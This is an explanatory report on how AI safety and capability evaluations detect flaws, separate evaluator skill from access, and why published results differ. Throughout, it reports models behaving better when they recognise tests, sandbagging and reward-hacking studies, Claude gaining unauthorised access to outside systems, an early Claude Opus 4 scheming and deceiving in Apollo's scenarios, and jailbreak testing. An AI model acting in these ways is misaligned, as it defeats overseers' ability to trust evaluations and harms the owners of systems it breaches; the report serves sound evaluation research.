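Apollo Research (2026) warns that some models may behave better when they recognise a test. Such a model can mislead teams with quite different methods in the same way. Kaur argues that if the model follows a single policy whenever it suspects a test, every team observes that policy, and extra teams add much less evidence than their number suggests. In the invented example, seven independent black-box null results would be slightly stronger evidence than one white-box null result, but if the model behaved better each time because it recognised the test, the seven might be little stronger than one of them alone.

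Reading the model's reasoning can reveal when it may suspect a test. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead to unlearning or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered nearly everything correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none of the control samples. A team that saw only the answers would also have found no deliberate underperformance, but would have been too confident in that result.

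Some apparent second opinions involve no new testing of the model. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from misalignment was low, they worked solely from the company's internal report. Such a review can catch bad reasoning but is very unlikely to catch a behaviour that the company's own tests missed.

### When the finding is wrong

A false-alarm rate of 2% may be optimistic. When the auditors in the sabotage study flagged every project they considered at least 54% likely to be sabotaged, they caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. If the prior chance of sabotage is 20%, a flag from such an auditor raises it only to 29%. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged, fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct. These auditors judged research records, so their error rates don't carry over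 directly to tests of models. But evaluators who interpret long transcripts or patterns of activations also rely on judgement.

Evidence from inside a model is easy to misread. The deception probes in the sandbagging game reacted to double negatives, and the honesty tool in *AuditBench* produced false confessions. Reward hacking can produce false findings in ordinary capability tests too, as it did in METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4.

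Mistakes in the evaluators' own software can also cause such a disagreement. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined audits that alter a benchmark's questions to check whether it measures what it is meant to. They found that technical details readers never see could produce an audit's conclusion. When they applied a six-point check to their own results for two models and five benchmarks, none qualified as confirmed. The study is small, but it is a good reason to ask for the code behind a surprising finding.

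Other findings are correct but depend on access that no attacker would have. An evaluator who edits a model's activations until it gives bomb-making instructions has learned that the model contains the knowledge. This matters if the weights might leak, but hardly matters for a chat product whose users can't edit the activations. Findings from fine-tuning need another check, because training on thousands of examples about the dangerous subject can teach a model something it didn't know.

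A danger found under unrealistic conditions can still matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Each time, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false. Although few customers would put a model in that position, the outside systems were real, and anyone who runs hacking tests could make the same configuration mistake.

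### How to measure detection power

Planting known flaws in a model is the most direct way to test whether an evaluation can find them. Kaur calls for a positive control, a model known to have the property, so that evaluators can count how often their procedure detects it. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate.

A company could, for example, make 40 copies of a model and plant a flaw in 20 of them. It would then give all 40 to evaluators who don't know which copies are flawed or how many, with the same access, time and budget as in a real evaluation. The share of flawed copies they catch estimates their detection power, and the share of clean copies they wrongly flag estimates their false-alarm rate. The clean copies are needed because a team that flagged every model would have perfect detection power, but its findings wouldn't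 help distinguish flawed models from clean ones.

Even 40 copies give only rough estimates. If the evaluators catch 18 of the 20 flawed copies, the estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. If the true rate is 68%, a white-box null result in the example would leave a 7.5% chance of danger instead of 2.5%. If the evaluators flag none of the 20 clean copies, their false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. They would have to test about 150 clean copies and flag none of them to show that the rate is below 2%. That many audits is feasible for AI agents but not for a human team.

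How evaluators count their attempts also matters. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. To repeat the trial, someone has to start again without knowing what the first expert learned.

The result applies only to the kind of flaw that the company planted. A team that catches 90% of planted backdoors may catch almost no sandbagging. Even for natural flaws of the same kind, the estimate can be too high, because planted flaws sometimes leave unusually clear traces and a real model that recognises tests may hide better than the control did. It can also be too low, since a red team may hide a flaw more carefully than training would by accident.

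Occasionally, a company gets a partial check on its search without planting anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems and found three. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that search had overlooked. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found all four again and nothing else as serious. This is encouraging, but finding four out of four is compatible with a scan that catches as few as 47% of such cases, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the scan.

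Most published null results come without even this much. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that companies don't draw out their models' full abilities and share too little for outsiders to tell how serious the shortfall is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's alignment assessment as a reason to think that severe, pervasive misalignment would have been noticed. It also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would reduce the assessment's power to detect misalignment by an unknown amount.

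Audits of a company's practices have the same limitation. Brundage and colleagues describe a type of audit that can catch negligence and cherry-picked results but assumes the company is not actively deceiving the auditors, so a clean result is no evidence against deception.

When no one has measured an evaluation's detection power, reviewers sometimes rely on what happens after release. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said that its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Public use is a good test for failures that customers would notice, but it could easily miss a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity for sabotage.

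## How can skill be separated from access?

Separating skill from access requires changing one while holding the other fixed. Published evaluations rarely do this, because the team with the deepest access is usually the model developer's own, so team and access change together. The cleanest solution is a crossed design, in which each team works under each access condition. The closest studies so far used AI judges instead of human teams, or human teams that all had the same access.

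### Why two reports cannot settle it

In the earlier invented example, the company's testers scored 70% and the outside team scored 40%. Suppose both used the same checkpoint, tasks, budget and scoring, but the company's team had full access and the outsiders had only the API. The 30-point gap is then the sum of an access effect and a skill effect, and the gap alone doesn't determine the size of either. Access might account for all 30 points, none of them, or even 40 if the outsiders are more skilled and would have scored 10 points higher than the company's team with equal access.

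The cases that help separate skill from access are those where a team has unusual access, such as an outside team with employee-like access or a company team that has to test a competitor's model through the public API. If every company team had full access and every outside team used an API, more reports would not separate the two. Running a thousand tasks instead of a hundred would measure the gap between company and outside teams more precisely, but it would not show how much of the gap came from skill and how much from access.

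### A worked example with four scores

Now suppose each team also works under the other's conditions. The company's team scores 55 through the API, and the outside team scores 65 with full access.

| | Full access | API only | Access effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company team** | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| **Outside team** | 65 | 40 | 25 |
| **Skill effect** | 5 | 15 | |

One way to get from 40 to 70 is to give the outside team full access, which adds 25 points, and then replace that team with the company's, which adds 5. The other way is to replace the team first, which adds 15 points, and then give the new team full access, which adds another 15. So access accounts for 25 points or 15, depending on the order. Neither order is more correct, and the usual compromise is to average the two results, which attributes 20 points to access and 10 to skill.

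The order matters because full access is worth 10 points less to the company's team than to the outsiders. Statisticians call this difference the interaction:

(70 − 55) − (65 − 40) = −10

A negative interaction means that access and skill can partly replace each other. For example, fine-tuning might bring out an ability that the company's testers could already reach with clever prompts but the outsiders could not. The interaction would be positive if only the company's team knew how to use the extra access. If the outsiders had scored 45 with full access instead of 65, access would have added only 5 points to their score, and the interaction would have been plus 10.

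The averages are a fair way to divide the gap, but most decisions depend on one of the four original differences. A company deciding whether to give these outsiders full access should look at the 25 points they would gain. A government choosing which team to hire should look at the 15-point skill effect if the team will work through the API, and the 5-point effect if it will have full access.

All of these figures are noisier than the scores they come from. If each score is based on 100 tasks and the four runs are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 11 to 29 points for the average access effect, 1 to 19 for the average skill effect, and −29 to 9 for the interaction. The last interval includes zero, so the experiment could not establish that the interaction is negative without roughly 360 tasks per score. Using the same tasks in all four runs reduces the noise somewhat, since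 a task that is hard in one run is usually hard in the others.

Social scientists call this arithmetic the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa developed her version to explain differences between two rates. For example, one city may have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because more of them die at each age. Her method assigns part of the gap to each cause and can treat their interaction as a third part, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition*. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder used regression to divide the wage gap between two groups into differences in workers' characteristics, such as schooling, and differences in what employers pay for the same characteristics. For evaluators, access corresponds to schooling, and skill (what a team gets out of its access) corresponds to what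 employers pay for that schooling.

Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, note that the two methods share an aim but are framed quite differently and give the same results only in special circumstances. With two teams and two access conditions, the distinction hardly matters. In the three-part version, full access alone would add 25 points to the outside team's 40, better skill alone would add 15, and the interaction subtracts 10, leaving the gap of 30. Giesecke and Jann, in *Decomposition methods*, warn that ignoring important interactions may produce misleading results. Here, adding only the 25 and the 15 would predict a score of 80 for the company's team with full access, instead of 70.

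The method cannot replace missing experiments, though. Economists can estimate what one group would earn with the other's schooling because both groups usually include people with many levels of schooling. Two evaluation reports have no such overlap. If the outsiders have never had full access, estimating how well they would use it requires a test in which they have it.

### When is one access condition better than another?

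So far, full access has counted as "more" than API access, which is safe when one kind of access includes everything the other provides. A team with a model's weights can run the model, read only its answers and learn exactly what a team with API access would learn.

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) gives a general condition for when one source of evidence is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. Evidence A is at least as useful as evidence B, whatever the decision-maker wants and believes beforehand, if and only if someone who had A could imitate B by adding random noise to A. Statisticians call this noisy imitation a garbling.

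The invented white-box and black-box teams, with detection rates of 90% and 30% and the same 2% false-alarm rate, meet this condition. Someone with only the white-box results could randomly discard about 67% of the findings and turn about 1.4% of the null results into findings. The altered results would have the same error rates as the black-box team's. So no reader, however cautious or impatient, would be better off with the black-box results.

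An ideal evaluator, who can use everything they are given and loses no time by having more to look at, is never worse off with additional access. Charnock and colleagues designed their three Access Levels so that each higher level includes everything in the levels below it, so an ideal evaluator would always want the highest.

Many real access conditions don't nest, meaning that neither team has everything the other has. One team may have the training data but only API access to the model, while another can see activations but has no documents. The first will probably be better at finding out where a strange habit came from, and the second at checking whether the model recognises tests without mentioning it. Terms of engagement can also prevent nesting. If the company can veto what a team with deep access publishes, the public may not learn everything it would have learned from a team with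 shallow access and no veto.

For a question with two possible answers, such as whether a flaw is present, Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that the comparison comes down to the two kinds of error. Suppose that under one condition a team catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones, and that under another it catches 50% and wrongly flags 1%. Of 1,000 models, 200 have the flaw. A regulator blocks every model that the team flags:

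| | Flawed models released | Sound models blocked | Total harm if a missed flaw is as bad as a needless block | Total harm if a missed flaw is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First condition** | 20 | 160 | 180 | 360 |
| **Second condition** | 100 | 8 | 108 | 1,008 |

The second condition is better for a regulator who considers both mistakes equally bad, and the first is better for one who considers a missed flaw ten times as bad as the other mistake. So neither team had "more" access in general. Theorists have proposed orders that rank more pairs of experiments than Blackwell's, including the one in *Blackwell without Priors* (2025), but evaluators will usually find it simpler to name the decision and compare the conditions for that decision.

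Real teams can also do worse with more access, because using it takes time and they may misread what they see, as the AI agent in *AuditBench* sometimes did. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found a large drop in accuracy in an experiment close to a crossed design, with AI models in place of evaluation teams.

Im had AI agents handle customer requests for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Two people then judged 120 of the conversations, including whether the agent had handled the request correctly. AI judges of different strengths read the same transcripts, with and without the company's policy document. The table gives the share of cases in which a judge agreed with the people on correctness, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations in the study.

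| | Without the policy | With the policy | Effect of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 60.4% | 61.5% | +1.1 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 73.7% | 58.0% | −15.7 |
| **Effect of the stronger judge** | +13.3 | −3.5 | |

The policy hardly affected the weaker judge but made the stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, much worse, with a 95% confidence interval for the loss of about 4 to 27 points. GPT-5.6 Sol became too strict. Without the policy, it passed six of the 11 conversations in which the agent had changed a customer's records against the rules. With the policy, it caught all 11, but the number of conversations it failed among the 55 that the people considered correct in every respect rose from 11 to 40.

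The stronger judge gained 13 points when it had no policy to misapply. But a reader who saw only the weaker judge's score without the policy (60.4%) and the stronger judge's score with it (58.0%) could easily conclude that neither skill nor information matters. The effects would probably differ in size for human teams, or for access to a model's internals. Still, a small gap between two evaluators doesn't prove that they were equally skilled or that their access made no difference.

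### Experiments that could separate the two

Five designs are feasible today, and they differ in what they measure and in how much the company has to give away.

| Design | What it measures | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crossed teams** | Access effect and skill effect | Every team does the work twice, and outsiders need full access | Teams remember what they have learned |
| **One team at rising access** | Access effect for that team | One long engagement | The team also gains time and experience |
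| **Exchange of harnesses** | How much of the skill effect comes from software | Some engineering and a rerun by each team | A harness may contain inside knowledge |
| **Planted flaws** | Detection power of each team under each condition | Training many altered models | Planted flaws may be unlike natural ones |
| **Shared transcripts** | Differences in scoring | Expert reading time | Leaves out elicitation |

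A team that has solved a task through the API can't approach it afresh with full access, so the tasks are divided at random into two halves. The company's team works on half A with full access and on half B through the API, and the outside team does the reverse.

If the halves are equally hard, this design gives the same four scores as the worked example. The company's team averages 62.5 and the outsiders 52.5, so the skill effect is 10. Runs with full access average 67.5 and runs through the API average 47.5, so the access effect is 20. Both effects remain correct even if one half is harder, provided it is harder by the same amount for everyone. But this design can't measure the interaction, because an interaction of −10 would produce the same scores as half A being five points harder than half B. Randomly splitting several hundred tasks makes a real difference in difficulty of that size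 less likely. But if each half is a single model with one hidden flaw, one flaw could easily be much harder to find than the other.

Giving outsiders full access is the most burdensome step for the company. It can get part of the answer without doing so by having its own team repeat the test through the API. In the example, the team scores 55, which splits the gap into 15 points from access and 15 from skill. This is one of two possible orders for splitting the gap, and it doesn't show how much the outsiders would gain from full access. The company's testers also can't forget what they know about the model, so some of the 15 points credited to their skill may come from inside information. Staff who have never worked on that model would give a cleaner comparison.

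One team can test the same model with increasing access, first through the API, then with fine-tuning, then with activations. This keeps skill nearly constant and suits a company that wants to expand access gradually. The team should write down its verdict before each new stage so that hindsight doesn't change it. But the team also gains time and practice with each stage, as the blue team in the sandbagging game did.

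A second, similar team that gets the same extra time but no extra access would help separate the effect of access from that of practice. Suppose the first team's score rises from 40 to 65 after a month with full access, while the second team's rises from 40 to 50 still using the API. Then about 15 of the first team's 25 points come from access and 10 from time and practice. With only one team in each group, though, the first team might have learned faster.

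The two teams can exchange harnesses, each rerunning the tasks with the other's harness while keeping its own access. If the outsiders trail the company's team by 15 points when both use the API, and the company's harness raises the outsiders' API score from 40 to 52, then 12 of those 15 points came from the software. The outsiders could gain them without hiring anyone.

Exchanging harnesses costs little, since rerunning a task set like UK AISI's would cost a few thousand dollars in tokens. However, a harness that relies on token probabilities won't work through an API that hides them. A company's harness may also include prompts that its staff wrote after seeing the model's training data, in which case some of the gain comes from access rather than skill.

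**Planted flaws.** In the tests above, nobody knows the right answer, so a higher score could come from lax scoring. If the company plants flaws and assigns the altered models to teams and access conditions at random, it can count how many flaws each team finds under each condition. A dozen or so flawed models per condition would usually be enough to show a rise in the detection rate from 30% to 90%, but a rise from 40% to 55% would take more than 170. The game by Marks and colleagues, with its four teams, was far too small to show the smaller rise.

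Both teams can score the same transcripts of what the model did, so that neither elicitation nor access to the model can cause a difference in their scores. The company has to release the transcripts, which may contain dangerous material, but it doesn't have to give anyone access to the model.

Evaluators who have the same materials can still disagree considerably. The two people in Im's study had the same transcripts, policy and instructions. They agreed on 84% of cases about whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but on only 65% about whether it had followed the policy. After they met to settle their criteria and judged the policy question again, they agreed on 74%. If two evaluation teams disagreed that often about what counts as a dangerous action, their published rates could differ widely even if they had the same access.

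### Comparing laboratories

Laboratories that measure lead in water or the strength of steel solve a similar problem by testing samples from the same batch at many laboratories. They distinguish two kinds of variation. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test with the same method and equipment within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories run the test.

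In the simplest model, a result is the true average plus a deviation that belongs to the laboratory plus random error. The variances of these parts, called variance components, add up:

reproducibility variance = variance between laboratories + repeatability variance

Suppose many evaluation teams have equal access to a model, and each tests it several times. If the standard deviation is 2 points between one team's repeats and 6 points between teams, the reproducibility standard deviation is √(36 + 4), or about 6.3 points. Two results from the same team would differ by less than about 5.5 points 95% of the time, and two results from different teams by less than about 17.5.

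Readers can use this to judge a gap between two teams with unequal access. In the example, a gap of 10 points is ordinary variation between teams and may have nothing to do with access. A gap of 30 is more than skill and luck usually produce, so unequal access may well be part of the cause. This comparison is reliable only if skill matters about as much on the new model and tasks as it did in the trial with equal access.

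If several teams also work under several access conditions, the same approach can estimate separate components for team, access and their interaction. The results would apply to evaluators in general, not only to the teams studied, as in the two-team example. However, the study would need many teams, and only a few organisations can currently test frontier models in depth. AI agents could replace some teams, but their results would show how much access helps AI agents rather than human teams.

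A repeatable result can still be wrong. Im's main AI judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. In most of the disagreements, the judge passed a conversation that the benchmark failed. Running that judge ten times instead of twice would have made its errors look more certain.

### What governments' joint tests have found

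The US and UK institutes ran the earliest joint tests of unreleased models, but they designed the tests to cover more ground rather than to compare the two teams. In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as CAISI was then called, and UK AISI published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In December, they published one of OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests in both evaluations.

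The hacking results for o1 show how hard such results are to compare. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in ten attempts. US AISI used 40 public tasks, of which o1 solved 45% and the best older model solved 35%. UK AISI used 47 tasks, most of them private. Of those it rated suitable for a technically minded non-expert, o1 solved 79% and the best older model solved 90%. At the next difficulty level, both solved 46%.

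o1 looked better than its predecessors in one institute's tests and no better, or slightly worse, in the other's. The institutes used different tasks and built their own agents, and US AISI's ten-point lead amounts to four tasks out of 40. Nobody could tell from these figures whether one team was better at testing. The published figures also differ slightly. The institutes' summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives o1's result on the harder UK tasks as 36%, not 46%. According to the summary, UK AISI was not publishing its biology findings at the time, so readers could not compare the institutes in that field.

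The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, came closer to a true laboratory comparison in its first exercise. Teams from the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download this model's weights, so no team had an advantage in access.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the US team measured 96.4%, the UK team 94.8% and the Singapore team 89.9%. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and how many tokens it allowed for reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The US and Singapore teams had used the same worked examples in their prompts, which may be why their final scores were closer to each other than to the UK's. Without the logs, a reader might have attributed Singapore's low score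 to weaker elicitation or even to a worse copy of the model.

The teams differed more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. This time they deliberately wrote different prompts. The UK team scored 73.3 and the Singapore team 77.5, both with basic instructions. The US team asked the model to reason step by step, spent extra time improving its prompt, and scored 82.7. Differences in effort and method alone produced the gap of more than nine points between the US and UK teams.

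The standard deviation between these three scores is 4.7 points, more than ten times the error of 0.3 to 0.4 that the UK and US teams reported for their own results. The usual error bars cover random variation within one set-up, not differences between teams. The institutes acknowledged in their o1 report that its error bars leave out the effect of changing the agent's design. But three teams are too few to measure the variation between teams. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 2.5 to 30 points.

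A second exercise, in February 2025, concerned testing in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third and largest, in which the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two openly released models on 119 hacking tasks from two benchmarks. They started with the same baseline of ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens each, and the same tools. Each institute then changed different settings, one at a time.

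In the report, the choice of benchmark affected success more than any other factor examined. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect, partly because the models worked around missing tools, for example by running Python from the command line when the Python tool was gone. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, reduced the performance of one of the two models. The affected model is listed as Model E in the report's results but as Model F in its summary of findings.

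The exercise does not show how much the institutes themselves differed, because its statistical model includes the tested model, the task and the settings, but not the institute that ran the test. The statistical model could have included the institute wherever several had run the same baseline, though three institutes would again have given only a rough estimate. The exercise did measure repeatability. On 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier benchmark, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

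It also revealed errors that comparing laboratories would miss. On one task, both models failed all ten attempts. The transcripts showed that the agent could not download a file because the virtual machine could not find the file's address, although the file opened normally in a web browser. Another task's instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. If every institute copies the same faulty task, they will all underestimate the model, and their agreement will make the result seem correct.

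The other half of the exercise tested how well people and AI judges could score agents' behaviour in tasks that involved fraud or private data. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, on average, one AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. Some disagreements came from the scoring rules. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the human reviewers scored this as a failure, while some AI judges scored it as a pass because the agent had not finished.

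The reviewers also disagreed about whether the same behaviour was harmful. Some insisted on a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to leave a case unscored. Seah and colleagues recommend that institutes agree in advance how to treat ambiguous tasks, such as whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The Singapore and Korean institutes examined the handling of private data again in a smaller joint evaluation (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026). They also attribute some of the inconsistency in scoring to differing opinions about a task and its context.

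## Why do published results for the same model differ?

Published results for the same model usually differ because the testers used different harnesses, budgets, questions or scoring rules. Unequal access to the model is rarely the main cause in the cases that outsiders can check, but most of those cases involve models that anyone can download or buy. Evaluators publish far less about unreleased models, where access may matter more.

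### An audit of 100,000 results

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Results that came only from the developer were more common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%) than on safety benchmarks (0.8%).

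Where several parties had scored the same model on the same metric, the researchers compared the highest score with the lowest:

divergence = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ (top of the scale − bottom of the scale)

The threshold for flagging a divergence was 0.05, or five percentage points. For example, three organisations published scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. This divergence of 0.142 is nearly three times the threshold.

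Of the 181 groups of scores that came from more than one organisation, 94 (51.9%) exceeded the threshold. Reuel and colleagues also give a figure of 7.2%, but that is a share of all the roughly 900 pairings with results from several parties. Most of those pairings probably had no two scores on the same metric, so they could not be flagged. The 51.9% is the better estimate of how often comparable scores disagree.

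Some of those disagreements may be noise, which the threshold does not account for. On a test of 30 problems, two problems are worth 6.7 points. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, there would be a more than 60% chance that two identical runs differed by at least 6.7 points. Real tests are less noisy, because some problems are easy enough for the model to solve every time. On a test of 10,000 questions, a four-point gap would almost certainly be real, but the method would not flag it.

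Other differences may arise because the results being compared are not for the same model or benchmark. The researchers used software to match the names that different sources use, and a manual check found it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. One of their examples is Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on the benchmark MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

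Published results rarely include enough detail to explain why they disagree. Repeating an ordinary test requires at least the temperature and the maximum output length, and 96.5% of the results lacked one or both. In the 180 pairings where both the developer and an outsider had published results, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the required settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none. Because the developers' figure is exactly zero, some of them probably did publish their settings somewhere the software didn't look, but most readers would probably have missed them too.

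### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 reasoning model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark created by Epoch AI. Most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released o3 and got about 10%.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's possible explanations for the difference. OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power, or a different set of problems, since an earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems and Epoch tested on 290.

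The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means solving 45. If the larger set contained the smaller one and o3 had failed all 110 added problems, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%.

The public version of o3 was also a different model, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release. But the best clue is in OpenAI's own announcement, which also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's. OpenAI had therefore seen both numbers months before Epoch ran its test, so poor testing by Epoch does not explain the gap.

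OpenAI also knew the benchmark unusually well. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems that form the core of FrontierMath. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the company had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them, and Epoch kept a separate set private. OpenAI could have raised its score without breaking that agreement by tuning a harness on the problems it had, but there is no evidence that it did.

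Computing budget and the version tested are the most likely causes, and skill is the least likely. OpenAI did not publish enough about its set-up to show how much each contributed. Epoch offered almost the same explanations for a gap in the scores of a smaller model, o3-mini. In a comment quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch added, "We lack full insight into their methods."

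### An early version of Claude Opus 4

Sometimes an evaluator's warning and a developer's reassurance concern different checkpoints. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against releasing it, because it schemed and deceived at high rates in Apollo's scenarios. Anthropic said that this version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, and that later training had largely fixed the problem.

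Anthropic's outside evaluator warned about an earlier version of the model than the one customers received, so both companies may have been right about the version they described. Someone who had heard only about the warning might wrongly think that Anthropic had released the version its evaluator considered unfit.

Nobody disputes that the versions differed, so at least part of the disagreement doesn't reflect either team's skill. It is less certain how much of the deception the later training removed, because the evidence comes largely from Anthropic's own account. Running Apollo's scenarios on both versions, with the same prompts and scoring, would be the most direct check.

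### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API and compared them with its own models. It warned that the comparison was not exact, because it had different access to Anthropic's models and knew them less well than its own.

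In one of the tests, most of the difference came from scoring. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model, each in about 20 variations meant to get past the model's refusals, and an automated grader rated the answers. The Claude models looked slightly easier to fool than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap.

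The grader tended to recognise blunt refusals but misread tactful ones, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. For example, one prompt asked how a landlord could turn away disabled tenants without admitting it. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 answered with a list of lawful criteria, such as income and rental history, and the grader marked this as a failure.

OpenAI's diagnosis is fairly convincing because it reduced the lead of OpenAI's own models. But the company does not give the number of errors, so readers can't recalculate the scores.

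A model can also look better than it is when its evaluators don't know it well. In another test, OpenAI sent Claude the messages its attackers had used to make OpenAI's own models disobey their system prompts. Claude resisted them slightly better than o3 did. That may be because Claude was more robust, or because nobody had searched for messages that would work on Claude. Attackers who had spent the same time on Claude would probably have found some.

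A team may not know which settings suit a rival's model. In a test that required models to tutor mathematics without giving away answers, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did better than Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. A tester who tried only one setting could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was more reliable.

Scoring rules also affected results on factual questions. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of them, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more things up. Counting every missing answer as an error favours OpenAI's models, and counting only false answers favours Claude.

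According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, both companies found that reasoning models resisted misuse better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. Public access was therefore enough to find this large difference. OpenAI's unfamiliarity with Claude may have distorted the smaller differences, but checking this would require Anthropic's own staff to run OpenAI's tests on Claude.

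### When everyone has the weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testing one controls for differences in evaluators' access. Llama 3.1 served this purpose in the institutes' first joint exercise. CAISI has tested several open-weight models from Chinese companies, running most of them on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings.

Teams can get very similar results on simple question sets. In late 2025 CAISI measured 83.8% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. In April 2026 the AI company Writer got 84.3% with its own software, according to data that Reuel and colleagues collected. The difference is about one question. CAISI also reproduced the developers' GPQA Diamond scores for two later models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

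#### Software tasks

Results agree less well when the model has to work as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software, CAISI (2026) says its scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harnesses and token budgets. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports a similar pattern in CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, where the developers' software scores tended to be higher than outside measurements. The suggested reasons also included the available tools, chance and differences in the dataset.

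Even the token budgets are hard to compare. CAISI allows 500,000 "weighted" tokens per SWE-bench task. It counts tokens the model writes at 100% and new tokens the model reads at 23%, then adds 2% of all the tokens it reads, including new ones and repeats. A harness typically resends the whole record of the model's work at every step, so the repeats add up quickly. Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens and reads 15 million, of which 400,000 are new. CAISI would count 492,000 and allow the run, while a team with an unweighted limit of 10 million tokens would have stopped it.

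Cheating probably explains little of the gap. CAISI searched its records and found that models had solved at least 0.1% of SWE-bench attempts by looking up newer versions of the code. The true share could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to explain a difference of several points.

Here the cause is almost certainly the set-up, though it is unclear which part of it matters most.

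#### Two months behind or eight?

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. In DeepSeek's own results, it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The table uses CAISI's scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
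| **GPQA Diamond** | Science questions | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| **FrontierScience** | Harder science problems | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| **OTIS-AIME 2025** | School competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| **SWE-bench Verified** | Fixing software | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| **CTF-Archive-Diamond** | Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | −14 |
| **PortBench** | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | −16 |
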